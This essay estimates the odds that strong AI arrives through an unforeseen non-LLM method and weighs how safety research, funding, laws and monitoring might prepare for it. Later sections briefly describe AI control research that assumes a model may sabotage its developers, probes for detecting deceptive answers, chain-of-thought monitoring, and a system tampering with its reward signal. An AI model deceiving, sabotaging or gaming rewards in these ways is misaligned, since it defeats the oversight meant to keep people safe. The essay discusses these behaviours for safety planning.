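LeCun said in 2024 that carrying out his plan for human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. The same year, Sutton put the chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 at 25%, though understanding it may not be the same as building it. People who spend their careers on a method usually believe in it more than others do, so the dates they give for their own approaches are probably somewhat early.

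At the other extreme, a critic of short timelines put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%. Byrnes answered that nobody could justify such confidence, even assuming that LLMs would fail. He added that he would not have replied if the critic had said "below 20%". Byrnes seems right about the 0.1%, for the reason Ord and colleagues give.

Surveys show that doubts about LLMs are, or at least were, widespread. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research, accompanied by a survey of 475 participants. A panel of 24 experienced researchers produced the report, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the survey's respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, as van der Weij notes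 in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies.

The 76% is a share of people, not the probability that strong AI needs a left-field breakthrough, and someone who calls an event unlikely may still give it a 20% or 30% chance. The question also covered only the scaling of current approaches, and an LLM with continual learning added would go beyond that while still being on-trend. The answers also predate the progress of the past eighteen months, which might have changed some of them. Even so, it is hard to treat the failure of LLMs as a fringe possibility given this survey.

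Readers who don't fully accept Byrnes's view can still use his estimate by multiplying it by the chance that he is right. Someone who gives him a 15% chance of being right about LLMs and the brain would take 15% of his 75%, or about 11%, and then add a little for other new methods.

### From 2% to 20%

The table below combines the count of landmarks with the race between routes to give the chance that a left-field method brings strong AI by 2051, before the on-trend route does. It assumes six landmarks per 70 years and varies the chance that a landmark is enough for strong AI and the yearly hazard rate of the on-trend route.

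| On-trend hazard rate | 2% of landmarks are enough | 10% are enough | 25% are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (LLMs never get there) | 4% | 19% | 41% |
| 2% | 3% | 15% | 33% |
| 7% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

A range of about 2% to 20% covers most combinations of assumptions that are easy to defend. An estimate far below 2% requires great confidence in one argument. An estimate far above 20% requires assuming both that LLMs are slow or fail and that close to one in four big new ideas would be enough for strong AI. Davidson's approach, which covers all routes together but ignores the progress of LLMs, gives 2% to 13% when it counts calendar years. The historical rate of jumps in other technologies, 2.5% to 5% per trend over 25 years, is also within the range, although most such jumps would fall well short of strong AI.

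Stricter counting favours the lower half. If only three of the six landmarks count as new kinds of method, and the winning method must beat LLMs by five years, the 9% in the middle of the table becomes about 3%. A stall in LLMs would favour the upper half.

The result depends most on the chance that a new landmark is enough for strong AI. Raising that chance from 2% to 10% multiplies the result by between four and five, while raising the on-trend hazard rate from 2% to 20% cuts it only to about a quarter of its value. Davidson likewise found that his result depended most on the first-trial probability, which is also a guess about how hard strong AI is to build. Progress in LLMs over the next few years should narrow the estimates of the on-trend rate, but it will reveal much less about whether one new idea would be enough. Forecasters also can't check their record on such questions because,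 as Sarma and colleagues point out, no AGI forecast has yet been resolved.

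## How much should a small chance of fast progress count in decisions made now?

Even an exact probability would not tell funders or researchers how much to prepare for a left-field breakthrough. They also need to know how much difference their work would make if it happened. The value of working on a scenario is a product:

value = probability × stakes × leverage

Leverage is how much one more unit of work changes the outcome in a given scenario. The tenth researcher on a problem usually adds more than the thousandth, because by then others have already tried the most promising ideas. It can therefore make sense for the next researcher to work on an unlikely scenario, even if most researchers should work on others.

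### An early surprise and a late arrival

Suppose strong AI has a 10% chance of arriving early, as a surprise, after only 1,000 person-years of safety work, and a 90% chance of arriving late, after 20,000. A disaster would be equally bad in both cases, so the stakes don't affect the comparison.

Leverage depends on how quickly returns diminish. If people are extremely unsure how hard the safety problem is, they may think it about as likely to need 1,000 to 2,000 person-years as 10,000 to 20,000. Each doubling of the work then raises the chance of success by the same amount, so the chance grows with the logarithm of the work *x*:

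P(success) = c + k × ln(x)

Here *c* and *k* are constants. One more person-year adds about k/x, which is twenty times as much after 1,000 person-years as after 20,000. If each doubling raises the chance of success by five percentage points, *k* is about 0.072, and one more person-year is worth

- early: 0.10 × 0.072 / 1,000, or about 7.2 in a million
- late: 0.90 × 0.072 / 20,000, or about 3.2 in a million.

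The person-year aimed at the early surprise is worth about 2.2 times as much, and any other value of *k* gives the same ratio.

But nobody knows what method would cause the surprise, so work aimed at the early case might not apply to it. The advantage disappears if the chance that it applies is below 45% (1 divided by 2.2), assuming that work aimed at the late case is certain to apply. If the late-case work had only a 50% chance of applying, the threshold would fall to about 23%.

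The answer also changes a lot with the probability of the surprise:

| Chance of an early surprise | Value of early work relative to late work | Chance of applying needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | Cannot break even |
| 5% | 1.05 | 95% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 45% |
| 20% | 5 | 20% |

So the earlier range of 2% to 20% includes values that would reverse the advice.

The argument never justifies moving everyone to the early case. With logarithmic returns, work is best divided in proportion to probability, so a 10% scenario should get 10% of the total. In the example, the early case has just under 5%. Once it has received about 2,200 person-years of work, another person-year is worth the same in either case.

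A different assumption about returns could also reverse the result. If the chance of success grew with the square root of the work instead of its logarithm, the early person-year would be worth only half as much as the late one.

Leverage is higher in scenarios that get little work, and an early date is only one possible reason for that neglect. LLMs might reach strong AI within a few years, while a left-field method might not appear until the 2040s. Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Suppose the work is also split 95 to 5, and the left-field route is a seventh as likely to get there first, as with the earlier illustrative rates of 1% and 7% a year. The next researcher would then be worth about 2.7 times as much on the left-field route as on LLMs.

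That figure is probably too high. People who expect LLMs to succeed can still do work that applies to other kinds of AI, and if LLMs stalled, many of them would switch to other work before a new method arrived.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

The example is a simplified version of a model by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that arrives "soon", meaning within 20 years, with work for AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years away. He meant roughly human-level general AI by any route, and he left out the possibility that it takes longer still. His formula for the direct value of a little more work is

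value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

The *p* terms are probabilities, and the *n* terms measure how relevant today's work will be. The *r* terms are the total resources each problem will have received by the time somebody needs its answer.

This model assumes that working today has no effect on how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so he built another with the opposite assumption, that attention to a problem attracts more attention and so grows exponentially. If someone increases the work done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher forever. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the value of extra work on each problem depends on how much people have already done on it.

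He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Eight of them estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. He also collected five estimates of each of the other ratios, without a discussion beforehand.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total resources, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
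| Work done so far, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Using the medians, soon work has about 3.3 times the direct value of later work (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). Under the growth model, it has only about 0.66 times the direct value (0.22 × 3), so later work is about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to lie between these two figures.

The estimates behind the medians differ greatly. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the direct model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion, and that assuming logarithmic returns has a large effect. He concluded only that the two kinds of work have broadly similar value, with neither ahead by several orders of magnitude, and that people should perhaps do more work on the early scenarios.

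He also suggested separate efforts for different arrival dates, since one strategy may not handle them all well. The forum post *Timing of existential risk mitigation* draws a parallel with climate change. If the climate does great damage within the next decade, the cause will probably be some unforeseen feedback rather than the slow build-up of warming from industrial emissions, so preparing for that would require different plans from preparing for 2080. Similarly, strong AI that arrives in 2030 could differ in kind from strong AI that arrives in 2050.

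Two of the estimates need changing before anyone applies them to an unexpected breakthrough. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues mostly thought that today's work would be more relevant to AI that came soon, because people can see the near future more clearly. That is reasonable for LLMs, but a method nobody foresees is unclear even if it is only three years away. If the relevance ratio fell from 1.5 to below 0.45, work aimed at AI that comes soon would no longer come out ahead in the direct model either.

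The probabilities have also changed since 2015, when Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon. He counted anything up to 2035 as soon, and the median forecast on Metaculus's harder question is now earlier than that. Early arrival now gets attention, but the possibility that it will come through an unfamiliar method is still neglected.

### The case for waiting

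The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, had argued a year earlier for leaving much of the research until later, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He calls the main problem with early research "nearsightedness". Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then learn that it was the wrong kind, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

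Work that increases or redirects later effort has the opposite pattern, since its benefits have longer to build up. Ord includes training, choosing better priorities, and recruiting. An hour spent recruiting early on, he suggests, could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought this general kind of work might be worth ten times as much if people did it early. In the example, a tenfold gain would raise the value of a person-year for the late case from 3.2 to about 32 in a million, well above the 7.2 for direct work on the early surprise. (Some of the recruits would be ready for an early surprise too, unless it came within a few years.)

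Money can also be saved and spent later. Ord notes that with a real return of a few per cent a year, it would buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. That would double the late figure to 6.5 in a million, nearly level with the early one. If only the late case affected how the saving turned out, an investor who expected a slightly better return should save the money. But if an early surprise comes after only five years, the fund won't be much larger, and there may be no time to spend it well.

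Readers of Ord's essay gave reasons to do at least some research immediately. One said that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do it, while only talking about research attracts people who like to talk. Trying something also teaches researchers things they would never learn by planning. Ord accepts that early research can help in these ways and can make the field respectable to academics, but he counts these as benefits for recruitment and direction.

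Another reader suggested that early work counts for more because it is a larger share of the total. Someone replied that early workers solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones to others, so the advantage cancels out. The reply is correct if everyone eventually gets a turn, because then only the total matters. But if strong AI arrives unexpectedly early, the people who would have worked on the problem later never get the chance.

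### Would there be time to react?

Researchers could more safely wait to prepare if they expected a clear warning. In a LessWrong discussion of *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a commenter suggested that AI might pass unmistakable milestones before it exceeds human ability. People could then prepare for whatever was actually coming, without guessing whether their efforts would apply.

If the danger followed within two years, as Byrnes expects, a thousand researchers who switched immediately could do 2,000 person-years of work, twice the total done before the surprise in the example. But two years might be too short to do the work in the right order. Ord compares some research to a skyscraper, whose builders have to finish one storey before starting the next. A project with five stages of a year each takes five years, however many people join. Ord was less certain of this consideration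 than of the others, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

Byrnes also doubts that the new AI could do the safety research itself. He thinks that by the time it was good enough to help, turning it into a superintelligence would take only a little more work, while making it safe would still take difficult new ideas. He therefore wants people to prepare seriously while the method is still obscure and fit only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier.

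His guess for the new method was 5 to 25 years, so he thinks preparation is necessary now even if strong AI is 25 years away. Ord, by contrast, considered 2014 surveys that put even odds on human-level AI by about 2040 or 2050. He called the intervening 25 to 35 years "a long time", with plenty of room to recruit people before doing most of the specific research.

Ord and Byrnes differ mainly about what people will see as strong AI approaches. Ord assumes that a threat gets clearer as it gets nearer. Byrnes thinks this one will look irrelevant until it is almost here, in which case waiting twenty years might teach safety researchers very little about it. If Greenblatt is right that the transition could last several years and produce useful early versions, Ord's advice looks better. Byrnes can already study the brain, while someone who expects a completely unknown design has much less to work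 with.

It seems reasonable to recruit and train people in any case, and to do direct research now where researchers have a definite idea of what the new method might be like.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth any finite sacrifice that believing in God requires. In a modern variant called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a trillion lives in return. If you think that too unlikely to be worth the money, he can promise to save a trillion times as many. Anyone who always decides by multiplying probability by stakes will eventually have to hand over the wallet.

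The same complaint would be fair against someone who gave a surprise breakthrough a one-in-a-billion chance and justified a large budget by the number of people who might ever live. Nobody can tell whether such a probability should be a thousand times lower, and the same reasoning could justify the same budget for countless other strange scenarios. People don't agree on how small a probability must be before this complaint applies. Small probabilities can be credible when there is evidence for them. Aircraft engineers guard against failures with far less than a one-in-a-million chance per flight, and they have test results and accident records to support their figures. Without such evidence, even one in a million is hard to take seriously as an estimate.

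People buy insurance against risks of several per cent. A house with a 0.2% chance of catching fire each year has about a 5% chance over 25 years, and most owners would think it reckless to leave it uninsured. Safety work is more like fitting a smoke alarm than buying insurance, because it reduces the chance of a disaster rather than paying out afterwards. The comparison shows only that people ordinarily act on probabilities of about 5%.

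A critic could answer that what matters is the chance that the work makes a difference, which in the example was about seven in a million for one person-year. But one person's share of any large project is small, and that doesn't make the project a Pascal's mugging. Doubling the early work, by adding another 1,000 person-years, would raise the overall chance of success by half a percentage point. The objection would hold if even the whole project had only a negligible chance of helping.

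The stakes matter less here than the objection implies, because they cancel out in the comparison between early and late AI. The factor of 2.2 would be the same whether a disaster killed a million people or ended humanity. The stakes do matter when choosing between AI safety and other causes, such as treating malaria.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that common calculations greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. One mistake is to ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, people who survived this one could expect only about four more, not millions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high risks can therefore make it *less* valuable to reduce one of them. If he is right, enormous future populations can't justify spending on tiny probabilities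 of disaster. But it would still be worth considerable effort to prevent a disaster that had a 5% chance of killing many people alive today.

### What too much weight would cost

Preparing for an unlikely surprise takes people away from preparing for something likelier. If the early surprise in the example had a 2% chance, moving a researcher to it from the late case would more than halve the value of her work. The likelier scenario would also leave little time to prepare if LLMs could reach strong AI within a few years.

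A false alarm can also damage later work. Suppose a loud campaign about an early surprise doubled the work on that scenario from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years. As before, this would raise the overall chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. If the surprise didn't come, and the embarrassment reduced all later safety work by 10%, the expected loss would be about 0.7 points. The campaign would do more harm than good if it reduced later safety work by more than about 7%.

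An accurate warning of a 10% chance will be a false alarm nine times out of ten. Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on early scenarios became too large and seemed too confident, it would look silly when nothing happened, and people might stop listening before the more likely danger arrived. He thought the people doing this work could guard against that. Researchers who quietly study an unlikely method and publish their probability seem to run a much smaller risk than campaigners who announce a date.

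But Cotton-Barratt thought that fear of embarrassment currently pushes people too far the other way. Someone may reasonably give an early arrival a 1% chance, but if it doesn't happen, everyone will look back with better knowledge and think the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask a person to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards.

Efforts against one danger can also increase another, which the simple formula ignores. Byrnes complains that researchers trying to replace LLMs already describe their work in safety-sounding terms such as "robustness" and "adaptability". When campaigners attack LLMs in particular, these researchers can agree with them and present their own methods as the answer. If Byrnes is right about where strong AI will come from, such a campaign might help bring about the more dangerous kind of AI.

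### How one funder decided

Holden Karnofsky had to make this kind of decision at the Open Philanthropy Project, the foundation Davidson later wrote for. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), he gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

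He defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is broader than strong AI, since a system that excelled only at science could qualify. His 10% covered every route to transformative AI, including new methods. He thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

Karnofsky gave little weight to expert surveys because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI. The list didn't seem especially long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. All three were his friends, and he admitted he might be in an echo chamber.

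Karnofsky's companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a 10% chance was enough to make the cause a high priority because the stakes more than made up for the 90% chance that the work would not matter within 20 years. Few people were working on the problem. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of only about $1 million a year. Karnofsky also thought a philanthropist should treat something 20 years away as urgent, because a research field can take decades to build. If the chance of transformative AI within that time had been negligible, he would still have funded the cause, but with lower priority.

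Karnofsky was not ready to spend very large sums that year. He mainly committed senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money, and planned a formal review after about a year. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, reported that the area was still taking a lot of that time. One of the main aims was to increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the risks, which fits Ord's advice. Karnofsky also preferred projects that would be useful in many scenarios, because he didn't trust precise predictions.

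He had previously rejected some arguments about AI risk because they resembled Pascal's mugging, and he still thought a probability shouldn't be called substantial just because no one could prove it was tiny. He thought the 10% estimate was different because his investigation could have lowered it, for example if his advisers had found many more unsolved problems. He also felt able to tell a 10% chance from a 5% one. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less, and did the same for a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers.

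An estimate of the chance of an unexpected breakthrough passes this test less clearly. There is some evidence for it, so relying on it isn't a case of Pascal's mugging. But estimates of the chance that one new idea would be enough for strong AI are still mostly guesswork, and nobody can confidently tell 2% from 10%. In the example, that difference determines whether researchers are moved towards the early surprise or away from it. A funder therefore has good reason to support some work on unfamiliar methods, but not to claim that the budget came from the formula.

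Karnofsky also once believed that technical work done in advance would probably be useless, because AI would have changed too much by the time it mattered. He gave this less weight once he took the 20-year scenario seriously and saw problems that researchers could already study. One was how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. His example, given a year before the transformer was published, was a program that learned to play Atari games. Reinforcement learning later became a standard part of training LLMs, so the problem remained relevant. But LLMs still use deep learning, and a method that replaced it might make much more of the earlier work useless.

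## Which safety work would still help if the method came as a surprise?

Most AI safety researchers work on LLMs, so a funder worried about other methods needs to know how much of that work would apply to those methods. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of the field expects LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He adds that many of them, when asked directly, agree that AI algorithms may change in important ways first, but answer every other question as if they won't. Nobody seems to have surveyed the field's beliefs on this, but there is some data on what its members work on.

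### Where the effort goes now

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work full-time in each area. These are some of the larger areas, along with two smaller ones that matter here:

| Area | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting LLMs by training them on judgements of their output | over 500 |
| Working out which computations a trained network performs | 100 to 200 |
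| Filters and monitors placed around a finished model | over 100 |
| Splitting a network's internal signals into recognisable concepts | 50 to 100 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 20 to 70 |
| Getting safe work out of AI that may be hostile ("control") | 5 to 50 |

The areas overlap, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each. A researcher from one of the listed groups commented on the LessWrong version of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that it listed three of his group's papers under invented titles, apparently written by an LLM. The first row consists largely of company staff who also make LLMs more useful to customers, so it is debatable how much of their work is safety research.

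Another count, from September 2025, listed about 620 people at 68 technical safety organisations. Going by its labels, roughly 120 of them work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), 100 on evaluations and 80 specifically on LLM safety. Another 210 are in a mixed category. Only 29 work on reinforcement learning, about a dozen on theory, and one, Byrnes, on brain-like AI. These last three groups make up about 7% of the total. The count misses many university researchers and includes one organisation twice.

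Published papers show a similar pattern. Three leading AI conferences accepted about 2,300 safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, based on an LLM's classification of titles and abstracts. Interpretability accounted for 28% of them, training methods for 20%, and the theory of agents for about 1%.

So Byrnes is roughly right about what people study. But someone who doesn't expect LLMs to reach superintelligence can still study them because they are the most capable systems available for experiments.

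Some money goes to work that would apply more widely. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. One reason it gave was that some research should still matter if today's dominant methods don't scale as expected. The fund exceeds £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used) and supports work in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. That is about a thirtieth of what Ineffable raised in its first funding round.

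### Reading a network's internals

One of the simplest interpretability tools is the probe. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, *h*, called its activations. To build a lie detector, researchers record the activations during honest and deceptive answers. They then look for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the following formula high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones:

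P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The procedure for building the detector carries over to any system that represents things as lists of numbers, which includes LeCun's world models and probably Silver's agents. The detector itself has to be rebuilt for each network, because the five-hundredth number in one network's list is unrelated to the five-hundredth in another's. Arb Research lists studies of planning in networks trained by reinforcement learning, and one that extracted concepts from AlphaZero, so interpretability already works to some extent outside LLMs.

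But researchers can't build the detector in advance, because they need the new system to produce the examples. If the system keeps learning, the meaning of its activations may change, and a probe that worked at first could fail within months. One small research programme in the review expects probes to stop working altogether if later AI runs on very different hardware, such as chips modelled on neurons. A system found by program search might have no activations to probe, but people could read its code, at least while it was short.

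Interpretability tools can also go out of date without a new paradigm. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into concepts, and gave the tool lower priority.

### Teaching an LLM to behave

AI companies' methods for shaping an LLM's behaviour mostly rely on what it has already learned from human text. A company can train its model to follow a document that calls for honesty because the model's earlier training text included millions of examples of how people use the word "honest". A system that learned without human text would not start with what LLMs learn from those examples.

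Some methods depend on language even more directly. In inoculation prompting, developers ask a model to misbehave slightly during training, so that it doesn't learn to misbehave when nobody has asked. This can't work on a system that doesn't follow written instructions. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AIs check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, works only if the system reasons in words. Developers can also remove dangerous material, such as virology papers, from the training text, but a system that learns from its own experience might rediscover what they removed.

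Still, these methods might adapt, as training with human feedback did when it moved from video games to chatbots, although that move stayed within deep learning. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) finds that research directions are rarely abandoned and are more often absorbed into newer ones. The first technical directions in its records date from 2015 to 2017, before LLMs became important.

### Theories of goals, and the brain's rewards

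General theory depends least on how an AI works. For example, suppose an AI chooses among many plans using a score that measures their true value imperfectly:

score = true value + error

If value and error are independent and follow bell curves around zero, then plans with a score of *s* have an average true value of

s × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, a plan that scores 10 is worth only 5 on average, and one that scores 20 is worth 10. A more powerful search finds higher-scoring plans, so the gap between score and value grows from 5 to 10. This is true whether an LLM, a brain-like system or a program search chooses the plan. This growing gap is one reason some researchers study "mild optimisation", in which an AI stops at a plan that is good enough.

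Engineers can't use the formula to work out how large the errors are in a particular AI, or how to make it stop searching. Much safety theory is similarly hard to apply. Some of it proves that a safety procedure will work in the limit of unlimited data and training time, which no real system reaches.

Byrnes's own work is more specific. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* explains his view that the brain has a reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He argues that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come from it directly or indirectly. The programmers of a brain-like AI could write any reward function into its code. Nobody knows what the right one is, and with the wrong one the AI would not care whether people lived or died.

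Byrnes spent years studying how the brain produces social instincts such as wanting to be kind to friends. By early 2026 he was trying to turn what he had learned into reward functions for AI. That work could also help with Silver's approach, since Silver's agents would learn from rewards. Byrnes has written a critique arguing that the "Era of Experience" has an unsolved alignment problem.

Byrnes's work would probably be much less useful for a method that doesn't use rewards. One reader objected that brain-like AI is only one of many possible successors to LLMs, and that some of the others may be safer. So Byrnes is also betting on a particular method, though the bet is very small, at about one full-time researcher.

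### Tests, containment and help from LLMs

Evaluations measure what an AI can do, so many would work on a new kind of system. A test of whether an AI can break into a computer network doesn't depend on how the AI learned to do it. Byrnes objects that the results would soon be out of date. A system that keeps learning could know nothing about cryptocurrency on the day of the test, spend the next day reading about it, and then understand it better than any expert. Testers could partly address this by giving the system an unfamiliar subject and measuring how much it learns in a fixed time.

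They would still need access to it. Byrnes thinks a new AI could reach superintelligence while its developers were still exploring what it could do, before they had released it or used it much themselves.

Control research starts by assuming that an AI may be trying to sabotage its developers, and looks for ways to get useful work from it anyway. Much of this research would still apply to an AI built by an unexpected method, because it doesn't depend on how the AI came to have bad goals. Developers can limit what any program is allowed to do, log its actions and cut it off from the internet. Having a trusted LLM check each action would be harder, because the LLM may not understand what a more capable system of another kind is doing.

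A related proposal, Guaranteed-Safe AI, would put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that allows only actions with a proof of safety. A proof is equally valid whatever produced it, so this would work for any method. But it requires a mathematical definition of "safe". Engineers can write one for some software, but nobody knows how to write one for a business plan.

LLMs can help with all of this research, and Byrnes favours using them wherever possible. But he warns that people are often impressed by proposals for making AI safe that turn out to be wrong. An LLM that wrote such proposals fluently might not help much. The tests by Kirgis and colleagues also suggested that agents are better at running experiments than at choosing them. Until a new kind of AI exists, agents have little to experiment on, so they will probably speed up research on LLMs more than research on the new kind.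 If one is built, they could then save valuable months.

### Laws that count compute and revenue

The main laws on advanced AI apply to developers based on training compute or revenue. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties.

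California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its fullest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to be closer to California's law and uses the same two thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the $500 million threshold.

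The compute thresholds may or may not catch a new method, depending on whose estimate of its needs is right:

| Compute to train the first strong AI | FLOP | Above the EU threshold? | Above the California and New York threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | No | No |
| Human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Greenblatt's thousandfold case | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Byrnes's figure is 500 times below the EU threshold and 5,000 times below the American one. In Greenblatt's case, the final training run would cross both, but the smaller experiments before it might not. A start-up with investors but few customers would also escape the duties that depend on revenue. Ineffable or AMI, for example, could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run without having $500 million in sales.

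The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but officials have to know that the model exists. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, which is when Byrnes expects the danger to arise. California's law covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, but only for large developers.

Legislators could lower the thresholds, but a threshold of 10²² FLOP would cover huge numbers of university projects and small companies, since that much computation cost about $7,000 at 2025 prices. Byrnes thinks that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Before then, he expects the crucial work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post the results online. He calls regulating them "a hell of an ask" and thinks it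 is too unlikely to be worth discussing. Governments do regulate small laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, but inspectors can look for a virus in a freezer. AI research would be harder to detect because anyone can rent a few chips and run code that looks like any other.

Limits on compute could even make an unexpected breakthrough more likely. One of Byrnes's readers expects that companies forbidden to train bigger models would put their money into finding more efficient methods. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, responded to Byrnes's criticism of such campaigns by saying that the group opposes more capable AI of any kind. A law based on capability would also cover methods that need little compute, but regulators can't measure what a system can do until someone has built it.

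### Watching small-scale research

Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden jumps as well as extend trends, with updates far more often than once a year. (LLMs wrote most of the first draft of their review, which the researchers then checked and revised.) They would track measures such as the length of tasks that AI agents can finish, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' opinions of how much AI helps them. Tracking these measures would work well for LLMs but would probably miss a small group with an unimpressive prototype.

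Someone could search new papers for promising methods instead, but false alarms would be a problem. The three conferences accepted 12,249 papers in 2025. In most years none would contain the crucial idea, but suppose one did, and reviewers had a 90% chance of recognising it and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. They would flag about 123 papers, each with a less than 1% chance of being the right one.

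The reviewers could check the flagged papers by running each method at a larger scale. A year's 123 runs would cost $1.6 million at Byrnes's $13,000 per run, or about $25 million at $200,000 per run, the price of a human lifetime's compute. Governments could afford either. But a safety team that did this would be doing the research it was worried about, and a successful test might create the dangerous system. The team could more safely test only at small sizes and look for methods that improve unusually fast as they grow, although it would miss some.

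A group's behaviour may reveal more than its papers, for instance if it suddenly stops publishing or orders far more computing power. Cloud companies can already see such orders.

### Agreeing in advance what to do

Early signs are more useful if people have already decided how to respond to them. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for revising plans, such as AI that completes several-week software projects without help, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. Triggers for a new method would have to be different. They might include a system that learned to hold a conversation without training on human text, or a model that learned an unfamiliar subject as well as the best LLMs with a hundredth of their training compute.

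It is hard to choose the right level for a trigger. If a single training run could be enough to produce strong AI, as Byrnes thinks possible, a trigger based on impressive results might come too late, but an earlier one would produce more false alarms. Somebody also has to be responsible for acting, and a small group that had just made the discovery might not have signed any agreement.

Reserves of people and money would help whatever the breakthrough was. The roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 could do about 1,200 person-years of work on the new method if they all switched to it for two years. Their number has been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate there would be nearly 5,000 by 2036. Most would know LLMs best, so some practice on other kinds of AI would prepare them better.

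A fund can make grants quickly if its reviewers are already in place. The Alignment Project had already vetted a pool of proposals when OpenAI gave it a grant, so it could fund more of them in the same round. An emergency fund could likewise have reviewers and contracts ready, although nobody could vet proposals about a method that didn't exist yet.

### Keeping a discovery quiet

Researchers could also agree not to publish certain results. In early 1939, Szilard asked other physicists to keep secret their findings about the neutrons released by fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway that April. American physicists organised a system for withholding such papers in 1940, after the war had begun. AI researchers build their careers on publishing, and most of them would have no comparable reason to stop.

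François Chollet, who is trying to build strong AI by another route, thinks OpenAI set back progress towards it by five to ten years. He says the company led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about LLMs drew attention away from everything else. If he is right, secrecy can slow a field considerably, even when companies choose it for commercial reasons.

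However, secrecy seriously hampers safety work. Byrnes points out that if details of a new method got out, many groups would rush to use it, leaving no time to prepare. If they stayed secret, outsiders couldn't assess the risks or help make the system safe. He thinks a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy and one group with a large lead that it would use up on testing. He expects this to gain months at best.

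As a compromise, the discoverers could tell a few outside safety researchers before anyone else. They would need to know whom to contact and trust those researchers not to leak the method. That is easier to arrange before the discovery.

### The case for concentrating on LLMs

The field's priorities may still be sound. LLMs are more likely to reach strong AI first, and if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there is very little time left to make them safe. Byrnes says he could be wrong about LLMs and doesn't want to discourage people from preparing for that possibility.

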